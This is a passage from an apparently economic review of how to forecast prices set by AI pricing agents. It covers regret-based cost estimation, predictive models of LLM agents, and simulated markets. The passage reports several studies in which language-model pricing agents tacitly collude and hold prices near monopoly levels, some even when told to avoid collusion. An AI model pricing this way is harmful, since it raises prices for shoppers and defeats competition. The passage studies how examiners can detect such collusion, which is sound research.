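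The method can need a lot of data. Lomys and Magnolfi tested it on two simulated sellers whose costs had an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. With 4 million periods and the most cautious allowance for regret, the method placed the average between 2.83 and 3.15 and the standard deviation between 0.83 and 1.61. With 500,000 periods, the upper limit for the standard deviation was 9.30. The sellers had far less regret than this allowance permitted. When Lomys and Magnolfi based the allowance on the regret that such sellers actually had, 100,000 periods were enough for a precise estimate.

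They then applied the method to Swappa, an online marketplace for used smartphones. From July to December 2023 they collected daily data on iPhone listings, which gave 259,102 observations from 4,980 sellers. They used data from all the sellers to estimate how a phone's chance of selling depended on its price and on competing prices. They estimated costs for the two largest sellers, which made the most pricing decisions and seemed most likely to use AI tools.

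Phones differ in model, storage and condition, so Lomys and Magnolfi measured each price and cost as a difference from the price of the same kind of phone at Decluttr, a company that buys and resells phones itself. They estimated that one seller's average costs were $56 to $84 below Decluttr's prices and the other's were $62 to $91 below. For comparison, they estimated markups at Gazelle, another company that buys and resells phones. They took its selling price and subtracted what it paid for the phone, plus 10% to 30% for shipping, inspection and repairs.

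| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Gazelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average marginal cost | $512–540 | $436–465 | – |
| Average markup, all phones | $21–45 | $25–51 | – |
| Markup on an iPhone 13 | $29–53 | $42–69 | $82–136 |
| Markup on an iPhone 12 | $52–76 | $37–63 | $84–114 |
| Markup on an iPhone 11 | $52–76 | $32–58 | $58–83 |

The two sellers' average markups were about 4% to 10% of the average selling price of $506. Gazelle's markups were clearly higher on the newer phones, but the ranges for the iPhone 11 overlapped.

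A structural forecast needs estimates like these, and Lomys and Magnolfi obtained them without assuming that sellers knew their rivals' strategies. But they did not establish that either seller used AI. They also did not make a forecast, though they suggest using the costs to simulate what would happen if Swappa offered sellers a pricing algorithm.

Some evidence suggests that the assumption can help with forecasts. Hartline's review describes a related method that infers what an advertisement is worth to each bidder in an online advertising auction by assuming that the bidder has little regret. The method predicted how bidders would behave after changes, such as a change in supply, better than classical econometric methods did.

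### What vanishing regret rules out

In the two-price game, vanishing regret rules out lasting collusion before the analyst looks at any data. Suppose both sellers always price high and earn 10 each. Either seller would have earned 12 by pricing low while the other priced high, so each has a regret of 2 per period, which never shrinks. Regret vanishes only if both price low in nearly every period.

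But the calculation holds the rival's past prices fixed. If the rival follows Harrington's rule, a seller that undercuts earns 12 once and then 6, so it cannot keep earning the extra 2 per period. The seller has regret by this definition even though it should not change its price. An analyst who wants to know whether agents will collude therefore cannot start by assuming that their regret vanishes.

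Allowing a little regret does not help much. If each seller may have an average regret of 0.2, both could price high in 10% of periods, which would raise their average profit from 6 to 6.4. Permanent collusion fits only if the allowed regret is at least 2, but many other patterns would then fit too.

In other markets, vanishing regret rules out too little. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that when two sellers can charge any price, some coarse correlated equilibria keep both prices above any chosen level. In an invented example, two sellers have no costs, and the cheaper one makes a single sale each day. If their prices are equal, each has an even chance of making the sale. Suppose they always charge the same price as each other, which is $1 on half of all days, $2 on a quarter, $4 on an eighth and $8 on an eighth. Each earns $1.25 a day on average.

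A seller that always charged just under $1 would win every sale. It would win half the sales at just under $2, a quarter at just under $4 and an eighth at just under $8. At each of these prices, it would earn slightly less than $1 a day. Neither seller has any regret, although full competition would push the price to about zero.

Learning algorithms may not reach such patterns by themselves. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that when two sellers both use common no-regret algorithms, such as exponential weights, prices in this kind of market approach the competitive level. But it finds that if one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other chooses the best strategy against it, prices can stay well above that level without any threat of punishment. An analyst who knows that one seller uses a no-regret algorithm therefore still needs to know how the other seller sets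 prices to make a forecast.

A stricter measure, swap regret, excludes the pattern in the example. For each price a seller charged, it measures how much more the seller would have earned by switching to one other price on all the days it charged that price. On the days when both sellers charge $8, each earns $4 on average but could have earned almost $8 by charging slightly less. Hartline proposes vanishing swap regret as the definition of competitive behaviour for pricing algorithms. It is a useful test of whether agents are competing, but someone who assumes it in a forecast is again assuming the behaviour they set out to predict.

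Assuming no regret, like assuming Bertrand competition, can lead an analyst to mistake part of the profit from collusion for cost. Hartline reports a simulation in which a regret test passed non-competitive algorithms for this reason. The test had no data on the sellers' costs, and the high prices looked like competitive prices from sellers with higher costs.

Lomys and Magnolfi recommend their method mainly for markets with many independent sellers, such as Swappa, where collusion is less likely. They treat collusion by algorithms as a primary concern in markets with only a few sellers. Most of the mergers that authorities worry about are in markets with few sellers.

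### Fitting a statistical model to the agent's choices

To build a statistical model of an agent, the analyst records what it does in many situations and fits a formula or a learning program that predicts its next choice. The analyst does not have to assume that the agent maximises anything. Unlike an assumption of vanishing regret, this approach can represent an agent that punishes undercutting, as long as the records include cases of undercutting.

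Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in strategic games. Given a model's choices in only 5 to 10 scenarios, their method predicted that model's behaviour in other cases with an average R² of 0.51, and up to 0.70. R² is the share of the variation that a forecast explains. At 0.51, the typical error was about 70% of the error from always guessing the average.

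They also found differences that a theory of rational choice probably would not predict. Models from different families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. The models cooperated more when they expected the other player's choice to match their own, whether that player was a copy of the same model or a stranger. A statistical model for pricing agents should therefore include both the rivals' prices and what each agent knows about its rivals.

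In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tried to predict an unfamiliar agent's next move in two games. In one, the players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay could be costly. In the other, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price, sometimes without knowing what the item was worth to the other side. The agents could send messages with their offers.

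The researchers trained their predictor on games between 13 leading language models. They tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. The students all used the same small family of Google models but added different instructions, rules and control programs. For each new agent, the researchers gave the predictor between 0 and 16 complete earlier games, and it then predicted decisions in the agent's other games.

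The predictor combined the offers and rules of the game with the text of the conversation. A small language model also read the game so far as an observer. The researchers discarded this model's answer but kept the numbers it had computed internally. A separate program then made the prediction from all of this and the agent's earlier games.

The AUC measures how well the predictor foresaw whether an agent would accept an offer. It is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen accepted offer a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the splitting game, the best version improved from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with sixteen. In the price negotiation, one version scored 0.81 with none and 0.85 with sixteen. A larger language model asked to predict the decision directly did 6 to 7 percentage points worse in both games, even with sixteen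 earlier games to read.

Predicting the size of the next offer was also possible. With sixteen earlier games, the typical error on a $10,000 split was $473 with the observer and $552 without it. In the price negotiation, the observer added little, because the offers so far already predicted the next one well. The larger language model did badly at this task, and in the splitting game its predictions were worse than always guessing the average offer.

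These results are encouraging for anyone dealing with an unfamiliar agent. However, the predictor had seen thousands of games with the same rules, so it was tested on new agents but not on new kinds of market. It was also tested on only one move at a time. To forecast a market price, an analyst would have to feed each predicted move into the next prediction for every seller, and the errors could build up.

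Statistical models have particular trouble with new conditions because they describe choices that agents made under the old ones. If an agent's record includes only rivals with low prices, the model cannot learn how the agent responds when a rival's price is high.

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, show how to test for this weakness, although they were predicting people. In their example, one player decides how to divide $20 with another. A language model instructed to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match people's offers perfectly, including offers the researcher had set aside for testing. But that instruction makes no sense if the sum is $5, while an instruction to be "self-interested but fair" could work in both games. The researcher has to try the two instructions in a different game to tell which is better.

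Manning and Horton chose instructions for their simulated players based on a theory of how far ahead people reason, fitted them to one game and checked them on others. They then defined a set of 883,320 new games and had people play a random sample of 1,500. On average, the simulation gave the choices people made 1.38 times the probability that Nash equilibrium gave them. Because the sample was random, the result applies to the whole set of games. For a similar test with pricing agents, researchers would define a range of markets in advance, fit the statistical model in a few of them and score it on a random sample of the rest.

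### Why not simply run the agent?

Economists have to model how a firm's managers set prices because they can't copy the managers and watch them in many hypothetical markets. But anyone who has an AI agent's software can run the agent as often as they like. A statistical model of the agent therefore seems pointless, since it can at best reproduce what the agent does. Running the agent also avoids having to decide whether it maximises profit or has no regret.

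This is a good reason to put the real agent into the simulated market whenever the analyst has it. Running the agent replaces only the assumption about how that one seller behaves. The analyst still needs the rest of the structural model, because the simulation needs demand and costs to calculate the agent's profits.

A seller can test its own agent, but it usually cannot see the instructions, control programs or underlying models of its competitors' agents. It then has to predict how those agents will behave from past encounters, which is the problem Shapira and colleagues studied. A regulator with the power to demand every firm's agent would be better placed, but it could not obtain agents from firms that have not yet entered the market.

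Agents also change. A supplier may replace the underlying language model, a seller may rewrite the instructions, and a learning agent changes as it trades. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across providers and generations in 38 games. The models became more alike in competitive situations but continued to differ in how much they cooperated. Cooperation matters most for forecasting collusion, so testing this year's version may reveal little about next year's.

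Each simulation run covers only one set of conditions. If three agents settle on a price of 1.60 in a simulated market, that result does not show what would happen if costs rose by 10% or a fourth seller entered. The analyst can run the agents again under those conditions, but cannot try every combination. With a model of why the price reached 1.60, the analyst can predict results for untested conditions and choose which to try next.

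Running the agent and modelling it therefore work best together. In the earlier bookshop example, the shop's records included no day when both shops charged $7.50, so nobody could tell from them how either shop would respond. With an AI agent, the analyst can simulate that day and record the agent's next price. The analyst can then repeat this for thousands of other price histories, fit a statistical model to some of the resulting prices and check it against the rest. This is much better evidence than merger analysts usually have about firms, but it is available only for agents that the analyst can run.

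## Running the agents against one another in a simulated market

An analyst who has every seller's agent can let them set prices in a simulated market for a few hundred periods and see where prices end up. But the analyst must first choose the demand function, what the agents see, their instructions and when to stop the simulation. Some of these choices can change the result from competitive prices to near-monopoly prices.

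### The standard two-seller market

Researchers have mostly used the same market, the three-seller market from the earlier examples without the third seller. Each product still costs $1 to supply, and the logit demand parameters are the same.

In each period, both agents set a price at the same time. The demand function turns the two prices into sales, and each agent then learns both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents do not know the demand function, and they can communicate only through their prices.

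Because the researchers wrote the demand function, they can calculate two benchmarks exactly. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium under Bertrand competition, and the monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge. With 100 shoppers per period, the benchmarks and one observed result are:

| | Price | Units sold per seller | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.473 | 47.14 | 22.30 |
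| Monopoly benchmark | 1.925 | 36.49 | 33.75 |
| Average observed in one experiment | 1.669 | 43.52 | 27.36 |

The profit gain index shows where the observed profit lies between the two benchmarks:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. For the observed result, the index is (27.36 − 22.30) ÷ (33.75 − 22.30) ≈ 0.44, which means the agents earned 44% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

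Some researchers put prices into the formula instead of profits. Here that makes little difference, since the price version gives 0.43. In other cases the two versions can give completely different results, which is a useful warning sign.

### From learning programs to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) made this market the standard one. Its agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation and revises it after every period. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices and then gradually raising them again. But a Q-learning agent starts by pricing more or less at random and needs a long time to learn, so it was unclear why any shop would use one.

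Language models avoid this problem because they can set sensible prices from the start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same market. In each period, each agent received its cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of market data and its own notes from the period before. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the researchers scored the last 50.

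Fish and her co-authors tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both versions made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and said that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions. With the second, they averaged 1.689 and the profit gain index was about 0.55. With the first, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level. The researchers later found that the results also held for GPT-5.2.

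Simulated markets can also test things other than prices. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) had seven AI systems compete to answer factual questions for ten simulated users, who switched towards the systems that had answered them correctly. Qwen3 had the best score on the underlying benchmark, with 29% of the seven systems' combined points. In the second half of the simulation, it attracted 58% of the questions if it had been in the market from the beginning, but 36% if it had just entered. A benchmark that tests each system separately cannot measure this advantage of entering early.

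### What happened when researchers changed the instructions

The observed profit of 27.36 comes from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and ran each condition 20 times for 300 periods. They started every run with a round of random prices within 5 cents of the competitive price to see whether prices would stay there or climb.

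With a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, prices climbed. The researchers then tried other instructions, some of them also on GPT-5.4, a much stronger model:

| Instruction | Small model: price | Small model: index | GPT-5.4: price | GPT-5.4: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.442 | 1.554 | 0.202 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 | 1.474 | 0.000 |
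| The same, with a description of how cartels work | 2.068 | 0.013 | 1.474 | 0.001 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | 1.782 | 0.611 | – | – |

Under the second instruction, the small model's average price rose almost to the monopoly level, but its profit fell. If both agents had charged 1.90 in every period, each would have earned 33.70 and the index would have been nearly 1. They actually earned 24.44, so their prices must have varied a lot between sellers, periods or runs. For example, if one seller charges 1.40 and the other 2.40, the average price is still 1.90, but the average profit is only 19.2 and the index is −0.27.

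This looks more like confusion than collusion, and Riemer and his co-authors also conclude that the extra instruction made the model less rational. Shoppers were still worse off. About 30% bought nothing, compared with 13% under the plain instruction.

A one-sentence instruction was enough to bring GPT-5.4's prices down to the competitive level. The claim in the paper's abstract that collusion persists even when people tell the agents not to collude applies to the small model, not to GPT-5.4.

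The GPT-5.4 result has another possible explanation, however. Every run started within 5 cents of the competitive price, so a cautious agent could have reached an index of zero by leaving its price alone. Starting some runs at 1.70 would show whether the agents compete prices down or just keep them where they are.

The estimates are also less precise than three decimal places suggest. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.31 to 0.58 for the small model's 0.442, and −0.10 to 0.47 for the instruction to avoid collusion. The second interval includes both full competition and the result of the plain instruction. More runs would help and need not be expensive. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the GPT-4 experiment with a cheaper model and then tested several remedies, at a total cost of about $100.

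### What happened when researchers changed what the agents saw

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used one language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and varied how it was connected to the market. One kind of agent set a price every period after reading the full record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices. Another kind saw only a summary of how much it had earned at each of its own prices. It chose probabilities for 21 possible prices, and a computer used them to draw its prices for the next 25 or 50 periods. A shop might well prefer the second kind, because it needs far fewer calls to the language model.

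The researchers compared the two in a harsher market than the standard one. The products are identical, the cheaper seller gets all 1,000 customers, and a tie splits them equally. Each unit costs 10 cents, no customer will pay more than 36 cents, and sellers choose from 21 prices spaced 1.3 cents apart. If both sellers charge 12.6 cents, each earns 2.6 cents on each of 500 units, or $13. A seller that cut its price by one step would earn 1.3 cents on each of 1,000 units, also $13, so neither gains by undercutting. At any higher common price, undercutting raises a seller's profit. Full competition therefore means a price of 12.6 cents or less.

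Ordinary learning algorithms usually ended up at competitive prices. The researchers paired seven of them in every combination for 10 million periods. Of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB, 20 finished at competitive prices.

Two language-model agents with the full record kept prices so high that consumers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. When both agents had summaries instead, consumers received 95%. The instructions alone can't explain the difference, because the summary agents that updated every 50 periods had the same profit-focused instructions as the agents with the full record.

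To find out which change mattered, Bichler and his co-authors went back to the standard market and altered the full-record agent one feature at a time. They ran each version five times and scored it with the price version of the index:

- Asking for one of 21 prices, or for probabilities over them, left prices at about the monopoly level.
- Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the full record with a summary.
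- Making both of these changes lowered it further.
- Adding probabilities and updates only every 50 periods brought it down to 0.13, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53.

Results varied widely between runs of the same version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. It makes sense that information about the rival matters most, since an agent that cannot see a price cut has trouble matching or punishing it. But hiding rivals' prices does not reliably keep prices down. Bichler and colleagues found that an agent that cannot see its rival's prices can still learn to charge more if the rival is a different kind of agent that keeps its own price high.

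Given this result, an examiner who wants to forecast collusion has to test the whole system that a seller will use, including its memory, its data feed and how often it updates. Gemini 3 Flash has no single level of collusion that the examiner could measure once and look up later.

### High prices and the reasons for them

The profit gain index measures an outcome, while Harrington's definition of collusion concerns strategies. Two agents can have a high index without either threatening to punish the other, for instance because neither has discovered that a lower price would earn more.

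Fish and her co-authors looked for punishment of price cuts by estimating how each agent's price depended on both agents' prices in the previous period. With the first version of the instructions, an agent responded to a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about 1 cent, and part of each change in its own price carried over into the next period. If the rival made the 10-cent cut permanent, the agent would eventually lower its price by about 2 cents.

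The direction of the response fits a strategy of reward and punishment, but the response is very mild. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and earn 32.7 each. If one cuts its price to 1.70 and the other follows to 1.78, the first seller's profit rises to 34.5. A response this small would not deter a seller that understood the market. The estimate may miss harsher punishments that the agents never had occasion to use. Forcing one agent to make a large cut and watching how the other responds could test this.

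Researchers can also return to an earlier point in a simulated market, change what an agent has written and see how its price changes. Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let it set its price again. The new prices were about 4 cents higher on average, for a product that costs $1. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. This is good evidence that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. Reading an agent's text without changing it is less useful, because in the experiments by Riemer and colleagues the agents' written reasoning did not reveal how collusive their pricing was.

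### How such a test goes wrong

A run can be too short to show where prices will settle. *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a small study by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues published by the economic consultancy Keystone, repeated the GPT-4 experiment with the first version of the instructions, but for 3,000 periods instead of 300. It used two later models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, with eight runs each. Prices drifted down towards the competitive level. The o3-mini agents reached that level within 500 to 700 periods, while some of the GPT-4o runs had not settled by the end.

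This challenges the earlier findings, because the high prices that Fish, Riemer and their co-authors reported come from runs of 300 periods. It doesn't refute those findings, since the consultancy changed the models as well as the length of the runs. Even temporary high prices could matter, because if shops change their prices once a day, 600 periods is about 20 months.

Stopping early can also hide collusion. In one run by Bichler and his co-authors, four full-record agents tried several times to raise the price and failed. All four then charged the maximum from period 74 onwards, which an examiner who stopped after 70 periods would have missed.

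In both cases, an examiner should look for a price that is still moving when the run ends. They can calculate the index for the last 50 periods and for the 50 before that, and should extend the run if the two differ. Averaging over the whole run, as Riemer and his co-authors did, makes the problem harder to see. If agents spent 100 periods at the competitive price and the next 200 at the monopoly price, the index for the whole run would be 0.67, even though the agents were colluding perfectly by the end.

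The instructions can influence the prices an agent sets. When *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions and 29% with the second. The average price with the second version was below the competitive level. An examiner who had tried only the first version could have reported that these agents usually price above the competitive level, which was not true with the second.

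It is hard to guess in advance which words will matter. When Fish and her co-authors rewrote their second version to say that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. In theory, collusion should be harder to sustain when sellers care less about the future. The second version's hint that undercutting usually increases sales did not work by telling the GPT-4 agents something new, because agents given the first version already had this information. It therefore helps to write several instructions that a shop owner would consider equivalent and see how far the results spread. If they spread widely, the forecast should be a range.

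An examiner can also mistake a weak model for a collusive one. Riemer and his co-authors gave their small model the same problem as a choice of X to maximise Y, without telling it that X was a price and Y a profit. The average price was 2.829, far above the monopoly price, and the price version of the index would be 3.0. But the agents were bad at the task. They earned only 7.24 each, and the profit gain index was −1.31.

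The profit gain index can miss this kind of failure as well. If both sellers charged 2.35, they would lose so many customers that each would earn about 22.30, the same as at the competitive price. The index would be zero even though shoppers were paying 60% more. An examiner needs to report price and profit together, because collusion raises both, while incompetence often raises the price and lowers the profit.

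A better safeguard is to test the model first as the only seller, where it has nobody to collude with and the best price is known. Fish and her co-authors used only a model that had passed this test, and the repeat of their experiment excluded DeepSeek-V3 because it failed. The small model used by Riemer and his co-authors did not do especially well as the only seller, earning 72% of the highest possible profit when told to maximise profit and 88% when told to maximise sales. In the consultancy's study, o3-mini found the best price in every run and GPT-4o in only a third, so the o3-mini result deserves more weight.

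Finally, a language model may have seen the test market in its training data, because the standard version has used the same published numbers since 2020. Fish and her co-authors point out that models might also learn collusive pricing from papers about it, including theirs. A model that had memorized the market could set a price of 1.473 or 1.925 immediately, without learning anything from its sales.

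If an agent remembers a benchmark price, its prices would jump to that benchmark in the first few periods, before it has enough data to work it out. Changing the numbers is a simple check. Fish and her co-authors multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, and a remembered price of $1.925 is useless when the product costs $3.20 to make. But changing the currency scale is not enough, because a model could still recognise the layout of the problem. Riemer and his co-authors want official tests to stay off the public internet and to change often.

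### Are these markets too simple?

Real sellers face uncertain demand, costs that differ from their rivals', new competitors, regulators and worries about their reputation. A sceptic could say that two identical agents playing one small game for 300 rounds will find its collusive solution, and that this reveals little about an actual shop.

Riemer and his co-authors give three replies to this objection. First, they added some of the missing complications. When demand varied randomly by up to 15%, 35% or 50%, the small model's index stayed between 0.45 and 0.48. Second, they argue that real markets also contain things that make collusion easier, such as predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors, so a simulation without them may understate the danger. Third, they say the objection would apply to every simulation. Nobody knows the true demand function in a real market, so nobody can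 measure how far profits there exceed the competitive level.

The first reply has some support. Fish and her co-authors still found prices above the competitive level when demand varied randomly and when one product was better than the other. The second is plausible, but other complications that are just as realistic hinder collusion. When Riemer and his co-authors added a third agent and adjusted demand to keep the two benchmark prices about the same, the index under the plain instruction fell from 0.442 to 0.154.

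The third reply goes too far, because merger simulations already rely on estimates of demand in real markets, and a simulated market for AI agents could use the same estimates. The missing evidence is about the agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that firms started using language models for pricing too recently to have produced much public data.

One could connect the two by measuring the agents' conduct in the standard market and using it to predict prices in the market of interest. The small model's average price of 1.669 is what two sellers would charge if each gave its rival's profit a weight *k* of about 0.42. In the three-seller market, the same weight gives a price of about 1.59, 16% above the competitive price of 1.370. But this forecast assumes the agents behave the same way with two rivals as with one, and the drop in the index with a third agent suggests they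 do not.

Running the agents in a copy of the actual market would be safer, but none of these pricing experiments did this. They all used invented demand functions, which were reasonable for testing whether agents can collude at all but are not enough to predict a price.

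## Choosing which other agents to test against

Most of these experiments test an agent against copies of itself, but real competitors might differ in the model they use, the data they buy or how far ahead they tell their agents to look. An examiner therefore has to decide which competitors to put in the simulated market, and that choice can change the result as much as the instructions can.

### When the sellers' agents differ

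Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the standard market and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They told patient agents to weight the next period's profit at 95% of the current period's, and short-sighted agents to count only the current period's profit. Agents normally saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices. A run ended once all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each version ten times.

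| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Periods until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.472 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | 10% | 141 |
| One sees its rival's prices, the other does not | 1.576 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent against Q-learning that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% | 1,000 |
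| Patient agent against Q-learning that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Patient agents of unequal size (32 and 14 billion parameters) | 1.775 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient agents | 2.000 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.632 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.514 | 3% | 1,000 |

For the three versions that ran the full 1,000 periods, the price is the average of the lowest price in the final period, so it slightly understates what shoppers paid.

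The researchers' theory predicted that differences in patience and in data would weaken collusion. In their model, each seller charges either a high price or the competitive one, and a single detected undercut ends cooperation for good. Collusion lasts only if each seller gives the next period's profit a weight of at least

*G* ÷ (*G* + ρ*L*)

where *G* is the one-time gain from undercutting, *L* is the profit lost in each later period and ρ is the chance that the rival notices. In the earlier two-price game, where *G* is 2 and *L* is 4, the required weight rises from a third to a half if the rival notices only half the time, and to 0.83 if it notices one time in ten.

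The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. A short-sighted agent gives the future no weight, so prices in its market should have fallen to the competitive level, but they stayed 10% above it. One reason may be that the model allows only two prices. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65. At that price, a rival that cares only about today's profit does best to charge about 1.55, which is above the competitive price of 1.47. A patient seller can therefore raise prices in the market without threatening retaliation.

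The model did not cover different algorithms or model sizes. For the number of sellers, the researchers relied on the older theory that collusion gets harder as more firms join. Their percentages need correcting because they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. That price falls to 1.370 for three sellers, 1.331 for four and about 1.31 for five. The agents' prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above these benchmarks, so even five agents were some way from full competition. Three agents reached exactly the price that a single owner would charge, 2.00, but they may have settled on it because it is a round number.

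A repeat with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per version, is harder to interpret. Two patient agents charged 2.312 on average, and a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one charged 1.999. Keppo and colleagues count this as support because the price fell when the agents differed. But the patient pair charged well above the monopoly price of 1.925, and measured by profit, the difference in patience made collusion more successful. If both sellers charged the average price, the patient pair would earn 23.9 per 100 shoppers, barely more than the 22.3 they would earn by competing. The mismatched pair would earn 33.3, almost the monopoly profit.

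### Models from different companies

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from four companies in a four-seller version of the market. The models were the cheapest ones from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each market had 20 runs of 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT, whose prices drifted far above the monopoly level. An examiner might hope to predict a mixed market by averaging these figures, but the averages were often far off:

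| Models in the market | Profit gain index | Average of the single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Much of this comes from each model's opening price and when it stops changing its price. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing them, so a market with Gemini in it tended to settle at a higher price. GPT never stopped adjusting its price, which kept its competitors adjusting theirs too. Prices stabilized in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the other 120.

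With 20 runs per market, the individual differences are uncertain. The result for all four models is the most reliable, and the result for Gemini and GPT is the least reliable because the index was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in ten more the next day.

Lee also found that the model that kept prices high made less profit than the one that undercut it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference shifted profit from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller, by an amount equal to about a quarter of the gain from full collusion. A shop owner who noticed this might switch to DeepSeek, and the market would then have a different mix of models from the one the examiner tested.

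### Narrowing down the combinations

Testing every possible mixture is impractical. Suppose each seller can choose among ten models and five sets of instructions, which makes 50 configurations. If the sellers are otherwise identical, the number of different three-seller markets is

(52 × 51 × 50) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 22,100

With 20 runs of 300 periods in each market, the agents would make about 398 million pricing decisions, compared with 176,000 in Lee's whole experiment. With five sellers, there would be about 3.2 million different markets.

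Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method that saves most of this work by concentrating on the configurations that owners would want to use. It treats the choice of agent as a game between the owners and estimates the payoffs by simulation:

1. Pick a few configurations to start with.
2. Simulate every combination of them many times and average each seller's profit.
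3. Put the averages in a payoff table and solve it for a Nash equilibrium between the owners.
4. Keep the other sellers' agents as they are in the equilibrium, and replace one seller's agent with a configuration from outside the table.
5. If the newcomer earns more, add it to the table and return to step 2. If no newcomer does, stop.

The prices that Keppo and his co-authors report are enough for a small example. Putting them into the standard demand function gives these profits per 100 shoppers once prices have settled:

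| | Rival uses a patient agent | Rival uses a short-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner uses a patient agent** | 32.7 | 26.4 |
| **Owner uses a short-sighted agent** | 29.8 | 22.3 |

An owner earns more with a patient agent whichever agent the rival uses, so in equilibrium both owners choose one. For step 4, suppose one owner switches to an agent that cannot see the rival's prices. That owner's profit falls from 32.7 to 24.8. If the owner switches to an agent with the smaller model instead, profit falls to 30.0. Both switches lower profit, so neither agent is added to the table, and the forecast is a price of about 1.80.

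Differences between agents lowered prices, but this is less reassuring because an owner who compared profits would get rid of the differences. The numbers are rough, since the prices for the mismatched pairs come from one run each. Other newcomers might do better.

The method saves the most computation in step 4. If all three sellers use the same configuration in equilibrium, the analyst needs to simulate only that market and the 49 markets in which one owner switches to another configuration. This takes 900,000 decisions instead of 398 million. Finding the equilibrium takes more decisions than this, because the first candidates usually fail the check.

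To show whether an owner would gain by switching models, a test must include the mix of agents the switch would produce. Lee's results cannot show this, because every two-model market had two sellers of each kind, and a switch would leave three of one and one of the other. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) covers every split between pairs of models in a six-player game about paying towards a shared target. In one version of the game, Claude Haiku 4.5 earned an average of 23.00 when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20, but 18.97 when all six players were Claude Haiku 4.5. *CoopEval* (2026) similarly tabulates payoffs for a game in which each player picks a language model to play for it.

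Wellman and colleagues describe ways to simplify markets with many sellers by treating groups of sellers as one. For example, a three-player game can approximate a market of 21 sellers. Each player controls one seller and assumes that the other 20 form two groups of ten, and that all sellers in a group use the same configuration. The approximation can fail badly in principle, but it has worked reasonably well in simulated financial markets with up to 216 traders.

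### Where sampling error enters

Each payoff in the table is an average over a limited number of runs. If two configurations earn similar profits, a few unusual runs can reverse their order and change the equilibrium. An analyst who had only one of Lee's two batches for Gemini and GPT would have filled in that part of the table very differently.

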